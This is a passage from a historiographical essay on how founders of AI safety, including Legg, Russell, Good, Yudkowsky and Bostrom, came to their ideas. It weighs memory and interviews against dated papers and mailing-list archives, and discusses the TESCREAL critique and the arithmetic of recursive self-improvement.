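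So Legg could remember correctly that he had thought of the name, and Goertzel could remember correctly that it was new to him, although it was already in print. Their memories could not have revealed the earlier use, but a search of the literature could. Historians should therefore treat "I coined it" as two claims, that the speaker thought of the term and that nobody had written it before.

Legg could also have come across Gubrud's phrase and forgotten it, since Gubrud wrote for people interested in nanotechnology, many of whom were also interested in AI. But psychologists had been writing about "general intelligence" for most of the twentieth century, and anyone who wanted a machine to have it could easily add "artificial". The case for borrowing is therefore weak by B. F. Skinner's test, because Legg had another obvious way to arrive at the words. I think he probably arrived at them himself.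 The term spread through Goertzel's book and the people around it, so Gubrud was a precursor with little or no known influence.

Legg's account of how he came to worry about AI has less support. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his expectations about AI in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His writing from the following decade is consistent with this but dates from after 2001. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his forecast for human-level AI, with a mean of 2028.

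These documents show that Legg took the danger seriously by 2008, but not that Kurzweil was the reason. Kurzweil is best known as an optimist, so his book explains Legg's dates for AGI better than it explains Legg's fears. Legg could have picked up those fears through Goertzel, who argued with Yudkowsky on the SL4 list. In one online exchange, Legg said his position was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", which is close to Yudkowsky's concern. He was telling another commenter what he thought, and had no reason to say where the idea came from.

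### Russell's old question

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, described how his view changed in *Human Compatible* (2019). He recalled that the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which raised good and bad possibilities without reaching a firm conclusion. By 2013 he had become convinced that the question belonged in mainstream AI research and might be the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on a general audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London.

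The textbook supports the first part of this account. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig asked AI researchers a question that baffles a panel of literary theorists in a David Lodge novel. In the 2003 edition, they listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success. Russell therefore had the concern, or at least had put his name to it, long before 2013. He says so himself and points readers to the evidence that he had not changed completely. This makes his story more believable than one in which he suddenly saw the danger, because people who think they have changed tend to exaggerate how much.

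Russell had the question by 1995, but it became more important to him in 2013. He later proposed, in *Human Compatible*, building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. He had written about one of the technical ideas behind this approach in 1998. It was inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's goals by watching what it does. At the time he wanted to explain the behaviour of people and animals, and he did not connect the idea to his earlier question until after 2013.

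Yudkowsky and Bostrom may have helped to make the question more urgent. In the third edition of the textbook, published at the end of 2009, Russell and Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on designing Friendly AI. Either of them could have written that passage, and Russell dated his own conviction to about four years later, so reading Yudkowsky evidently didn't convince him at once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, so it can't have convinced Russell by November 2013 unless he saw a draft, although he could have read Bostrom's papers.

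Russell certainly held the new view by 1 May 2014, when he, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. They named Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes among the few places doing serious research on the subject, so Russell knew about both groups within six months of the Dulwich talk. A recording of the talk, or his notes for it, would show whether he mentioned them then.

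In *Human Compatible*, Russell gave a prominent place to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Wiener clearly anticipated Russell's argument, but a citation in 2019 can't show whether Wiener prompted the change in 2013 or Russell found the quotation useful afterwards.

### Papers and mailing lists

Good's opinions are the best documented of the three. His papers of 1959, 1965 and 1970 have firm dates, and nobody can quietly revise them the way Yudkowsky revised "Staring Into The Singularity". Vinge left nothing comparable from before 1982. We can also identify the likely sources of Good's paper more confidently than Vinge's sources for the singularity, because Good acknowledged Hebb at the time and was writing about perceptrons by 1959.

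The mailing lists are much better evidence of changes of mind. Bostrom's view changed from a slow AI takeover to a fast one overnight in September 1996, and anyone can read the message from Clemmensen that came in between. Russell discussed the danger in his textbook in 2003 and Yudkowsky's proposal in 2009, but no new edition appeared between the end of 2009 and 2020, so the textbook cannot show what happened to his thinking in 2013. Good changed his mind at some point between 1970 and 1998, and none of these documents narrows that down.

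Academic papers also leave out the failed arguments. The Extropians archive has Yudkowsky's objections to Bostrom's proposal, although Yudkowsky later changed his mind. Scientists usually have such arguments in conversation, private letters or email. Good is an exception because he kept so much. He told Banks that his bound papers ran to 8,932 pages by 1990, that the university library had copies, and that he had given historians most of his notes on the early Manchester computer. Those notes date from about 1945 to 1948, so they might show what he thought about intelligent machines soon after his talks with Turing.

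Legg belongs to both groups. He wrote a thesis and helped found a major laboratory, but he also kept a blog and argued in public comment threads. The most useful document about the term he is known for would be an email from around 2002. If Goertzel's friends have deleted their copies, the best substitute may be the archive of SL4, where Goertzel was writing at the time and could have tried out the new name.

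## How do audience and reputation shape what founders say?

A founder who remembers three influences may mention only the one that suits the occasion, so some of the gaps between what the founders wrote and what they later said may not be due to forgetting.

The sociologist Steve Woolgar took up this problem in the 1970s, when he studied the discovery of pulsars, stars that give off regular pulses of radio waves. Jocelyn Bell first noticed them at Cambridge in 1967. According to AIP's *Steve Woolgar research materials on pulsars*, he interviewed 39 scientists, including Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish. In a 1976 article about using such "discovery accounts" to write history, he argued that scientists produce them for particular purposes and tell them differently in different settings, so a historian can't simply combine them.

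### What a biochemist wrote and what he said

In 1979 and 1980, Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists about how cells make ATP, the molecule they use to carry energy. The 34 were about half of the British and American scientists who published regularly on the subject. *Contexts of scientific discourse* (Gilbert and Mulkay, 1984) compares what two of the biochemists said in their interviews with what they had published.

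One of the two, whom they call Leman, had written a paper supporting a new model, in which a cell needs energy to release ATP rather than to make it. In the introduction, he called the older view a long-held assumption, wrote that recent results from several laboratories suggested the new one, and proposed a critical test. In the interview, he said that the head of his laboratory had run into a seminar, pulled him out and convinced him of the idea in about thirty seconds. "It really was like a bolt," he said. He and the head of the laboratory then designed experiments to support the model, and Leman's paper cites the results of those experiments as having suggested it.

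Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that scientists explain their work in two ways. In papers they use an "empiricist" account, in which the data lead to the theory, while in conversation they also use a "contingent" one, in which hunches, friendships and habits matter. One biochemist, Spender, told them that he used the chemical mannitol because somebody in Japan had used it ten years earlier and he saw no reason to change.

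The interview is not necessarily more accurate than the paper, because people like to hear about sudden revelations. Leman's bolt is that sort of scene, and so is Yudkowsky's page 47.

Gilbert and Mulkay treated neither version as definitive. In *A possible history of the field*, another chapter of their book, they pieced together a plausible history from the interviews but warned that it was a "fragile construction" because they had ignored disagreements among the accounts. Elsewhere they said that sociologists should stop trying to establish what scientists had done and instead study how scientists talk about it.

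In *Talking History*, Shapin (1984) accepted that scientists talk differently to different audiences and that no kind of talk gives historians direct access to the past. But he pointed out that historians routinely compare a scientist's statements with each other and with what the scientist did, and may well distrust the statement they hear most often. He added that Gilbert and Mulkay were interpreting too, since they had to decide which kind of talk a quotation belonged to.

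Gilbert and Mulkay's own work supports him. They looked up the references in Leman's paper and found that "several laboratories" seemed to mean no more than two, and that Leman had worked in one of them. They learned this about what happened by checking an account against documents. Golinski (1990) reports in *The Theory of Practice and the Practice of Theory* that historians generally answer that conflicting accounts oblige them to find good ways of choosing between them, but don't make the choice arbitrary.

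An account written for a purpose can still be true. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays had an obvious purpose, yet his account of the fallback morality matches what he wrote in September 2000. Knowing an account's purpose is useful because it suggests the likely direction of any errors.

### A story with a lesson

Yudkowsky wrote those essays to teach people how to reason, using his own mistakes as the examples. A lesson like this works best if the mistake is large and the author recovers from it completely. He told John Horgan in a Scientific American interview that people who make a mistake should say "Oops", admit they were "not even a little right" and get on with their lives.

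An author who believes this has a reason to describe his younger self as wrong about everything, and the essays tend to do so. He left out his admission of November 2000, his 1998 message about human extinction and his critics on the Extropians list. He had mentioned those critics in December 2004, so he may have remembered them four years later and judged them unnecessary to the story.

Faulty memory would produce many of the same errors. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need to find an account he gave to a different audience at about the same time. If he described the list's critics in a private letter from 2008, we would know he had not forgotten them.

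Historians are usually more willing to believe a statement that makes the speaker look bad, but whether it does depends on who is listening. Many of Yudkowsky's readers admired people who change their minds, so confessing to an enormous mistake may have improved his reputation with them. A professor or a potential funder might have taken the same confession as a reason to ignore him.

### "A different person"

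On his website, Yudkowsky asks visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, explaining that he has been online since he was young because his parents were early adopters. The request is fair because most people's teenage opinions have disappeared, while his are easy to find. But the cut-off also covers *Creating Friendly AI*, his first long work on the subject he became known for.

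On another page, Yudkowsky calls everything dated 2002 or earlier obsolete, but then lists a chapter he wrote in 2002 as still "a decent hypothesis" about the evolution of human intelligence. These cutoff dates are rough warnings to readers, so they are poor evidence of when he changed his mind.

He neither rejects nor hides his transhumanism in them. The second page also lists his essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", in which he asks why life and health should stop being good at a certain age.

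Bostrom's position is less clear. A remark attributed to him about transhumanism, "I have myself left", would plainly distance him from it, but no dated original has turned up. Without one, we can't tell whether he meant the organisations, the mailing lists or the ideas. When Raskin asked Bostrom whether anyone had been a mentor to him, he answered, "Some of those dead people whose books I read as a teenager", and named no one from the lists. But he also said that he follows discussion of AI on LessWrong and that many of his friends and colleagues love science fiction, so he wasn't hiding these associations.

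In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He said the message did not represent his views, then or now. He can report his current views, but he has to rely on memory for what he believed in 1996, and the students in the busing experiment misremembered their own earlier attitudes. He also had a strong reason to give that answer. His other messages from those years would be better evidence of what he believed then.

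### Respectable ancestors

Golinski notes that scientific writers choose their citations deliberately and borrow authority from earlier work. Wilson goes further in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, arguing that writing history is part of doing science. The founders' choice of predecessors changed over time.

| Writer | Early text and the sources in it | Later text and the sources in it |
|---|---|---|
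| Vinge | *Omni* column, 1983: no predecessor | NASA paper, 1993: von Neumann and Good |
| Yudkowsky | Messages of 1996 and 1998: Vinge and Hofstadter | Website, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013: Good |
| Bostrom | Messages of 1996: Hanson and Clemmensen | History of transhumanism, 2005: von Neumann and Good |
| Russell | Textbook, 1995: a David Lodge novel | *Human Compatible*, 2019: Turing and Wiener |

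In each row, the writer first mentions the famous scientists years after first raising the subject. A full search of everything the writers wrote might move some of the dates back. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the writers had the idea first and found their predecessors later, as Vinge said he did.

This doesn't show that they cited the scientists to impress readers. A scholarly paper needs references, unlike a magazine column or a mailing-list post. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could also both have come across Good in Vinge's 1993 paper, in which case Yudkowsky learned of the statistician his website now credits from a science fiction writer.

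Neither of the two web pages that credit Good mentions Vinge, and Yudkowsky has explained why he stopped using Vinge's word, "Singularity". He wrote that it had a much narrower meaning when his institute began, and had since acquired "unsavory connotations". The institute dropped the word from its name in 2013, and Bostrom gave a similar reason for avoiding it in *Superintelligence*. Reputation therefore played some part, but so did the change in meaning. Yudkowsky was interested in machines that improve themselves, which was Good's subject, while many people associated the word with Ray Kurzweil's forecasts based on the growth of computing power, and Yudkowsky rejects those forecasts.

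Yudkowsky's choice of predecessor also fits his audience. In 1998 he named Vinge when telling fellow enthusiasts how he had found his purpose in life. He named Good when responding to Horgan, who had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy.

### The interviewer's questions

Horgan began the published interview by comparing Yudkowsky's beliefs with those of a geneticist who believes Jesus rose from the dead. He then asked whether Yudkowsky was religious, whether he had a shot at immortality and whether he might become a "superintelligent cyborg". Yudkowsky replied that he did not want to be a cyborg, and asked why Horgan had added that detail. Someone who read only a summary could easily think Yudkowsky had raised these subjects.

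Interviewers have also introduced Bostrom in ways that suit their topics. *The ideas interview* (Sutherland, 2006) presented him to *Guardian* readers as a transhumanist, and *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007) presented him as a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. The interviewer for Oxford Alumni Magazine (2009) opened with a question about human enhancement, so Bostrom talked about smart drugs. The stated topic of IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity* was transhumanism, but the first question was about superintelligence. *The New Yorker* called its 2015 profile "The Doomsday Invention".

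Bostrom had argued in 1996 that a malicious AI could annihilate humanity, but a historian who relied on these titles and questions would think he was a transhumanist who discovered AI later. He did come to spend more of his time on AI, but other people also became more interested in asking him about it.

### Two histories from the same testimony

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a highly critical history of the field's origins. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces their argument that the values behind the race to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

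Much of their case rests on documented facts that do not depend on anyone's memory. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to the same transhumanist mailing list, Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, and Yudkowsky's institute took its name from the singularity.

In his own history of transhumanism, Bostrom presented the movement as the latest form of a desire "as ancient as our species itself." He began with burial rites and included Huxley among its forebears. A sympathetic reader sees a long and distinguished lineage, but a critic can point to Huxley and ask about eugenics.

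The weakest step is inferring people's motives from their membership in a movement. Much of the evidence that eugenics shaped people's reasons for building AGI is resemblance and what the builders have said about themselves. Legg, for example, was recalling something from more than twenty years earlier when he said he formed his expectations after reading Kurzweil. People who belong to a movement can also reject much of what its other members think. In his earliest known messages about dangerous AI, Bostrom argued against the optimism of other people on the mailing list.

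Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The Extropians archive partly supports this doubt. In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who would both have fallen under the label, disagreed about whether to give a superintelligence fixed moral values at all. But the label does draw attention to real connections between people and organisations that a list of scientific papers would miss.

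Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) also connects today's AI companies with transhumanism and science fiction. In his review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) writes that longtermists, rationalists and others all found inspiration in Vinge's singularity, which he describes as a feedback loop of machines making themselves smarter. Good had published the idea of that loop before Vinge sold his first story. The known messages suggest that Hanson and Clemmensen were more immediate influences on Bostrom. Farrell also lists Bostrom among effective altruists who moved from causes such as mosquito nets to the far future, but Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, several years before effective altruism had a name.

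Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom seems to have published a detailed reply to Becker's history. Becker, however, has written a scathing review of a more recent work by Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), co-written with Nate Soares. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf praises the review and introduces a conversation about everything in the book that annoyed him and Becker. Historians also have audiences, and Hachette's page for Becker's own book, *More Everything Forever* (2025), advertises "bad science and sinister ideas", a framing as strong as any in the magazine profiles.

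The case for a scientific ancestry rests mainly on dates. Turing, Good and Wiener had all discussed the dangers of intelligent machines by 1960, before Vinge published his first story and decades before the Extropians list existed. Russell raised his 1995 question in a mainstream textbook. People could evidently come to worry about these dangers without transhumanism.

This makes Turing, Wiener and Good precursors, but supporters of the scientific ancestry also need to show that the founders learned from them. To show this, they have to rely on testimony as much as Gebru and Torres do. Only Good's memory connects his thinking about machines with his wartime conversations with Turing, and the main source for Russell's change of mind in 2013 is his own account. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's messages from the 1990s fit the transhumanist history better, because they show the two men taking ideas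 from Vinge and other people on the list.

The scientific and fictional influences also overlap. When Turing predicted that machines would take control, he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Vinge and Moravec each had connections to both science and science fiction. A history that traces AI safety only to science, or only to fiction, leaves out part of what these people read and wrote.

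### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

Critics sometimes treat an idea's embarrassing origin as a refutation. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that warnings about AI resemble older fears, and so matter less for policy and are more interesting as "repressed ancient anxieties". But an old fear can be about a real danger, as the fear of floods is. Farrell is more careful, accepting that the visions Becker describes are not inherently stupid and that AI's early breakthroughs might not have happened without them.

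Yudkowsky answered the same kind of argument in his interview with Horgan, saying that nobody can forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". He asked what would happen if an AI made an improvement of size δ to itself and this let it find another of size kδ. If the same thing keeps happening, the total after n improvements is

δ(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is 0.5, the total never reaches 2δ. If k stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times as large as the first. The value of k depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms, not on whether the idea came from Good's paper or from a story about a chimpanzee.

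The same reasoning applies to citing respected predecessors. Turing's reputation doesn't affect k, so citing him doesn't answer someone who doubts that machines can keep improving themselves.

Where people got a conclusion matters to anyone counting how many reached it independently, but someone who has examined the argument directly has less need to know who thought of it first.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on historical claims, such as whether Julian Huxley influenced anyone. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, one of their objections to AGI is that its uses are undefined. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but cannot properly test the safety of one that is supposed to do everything.
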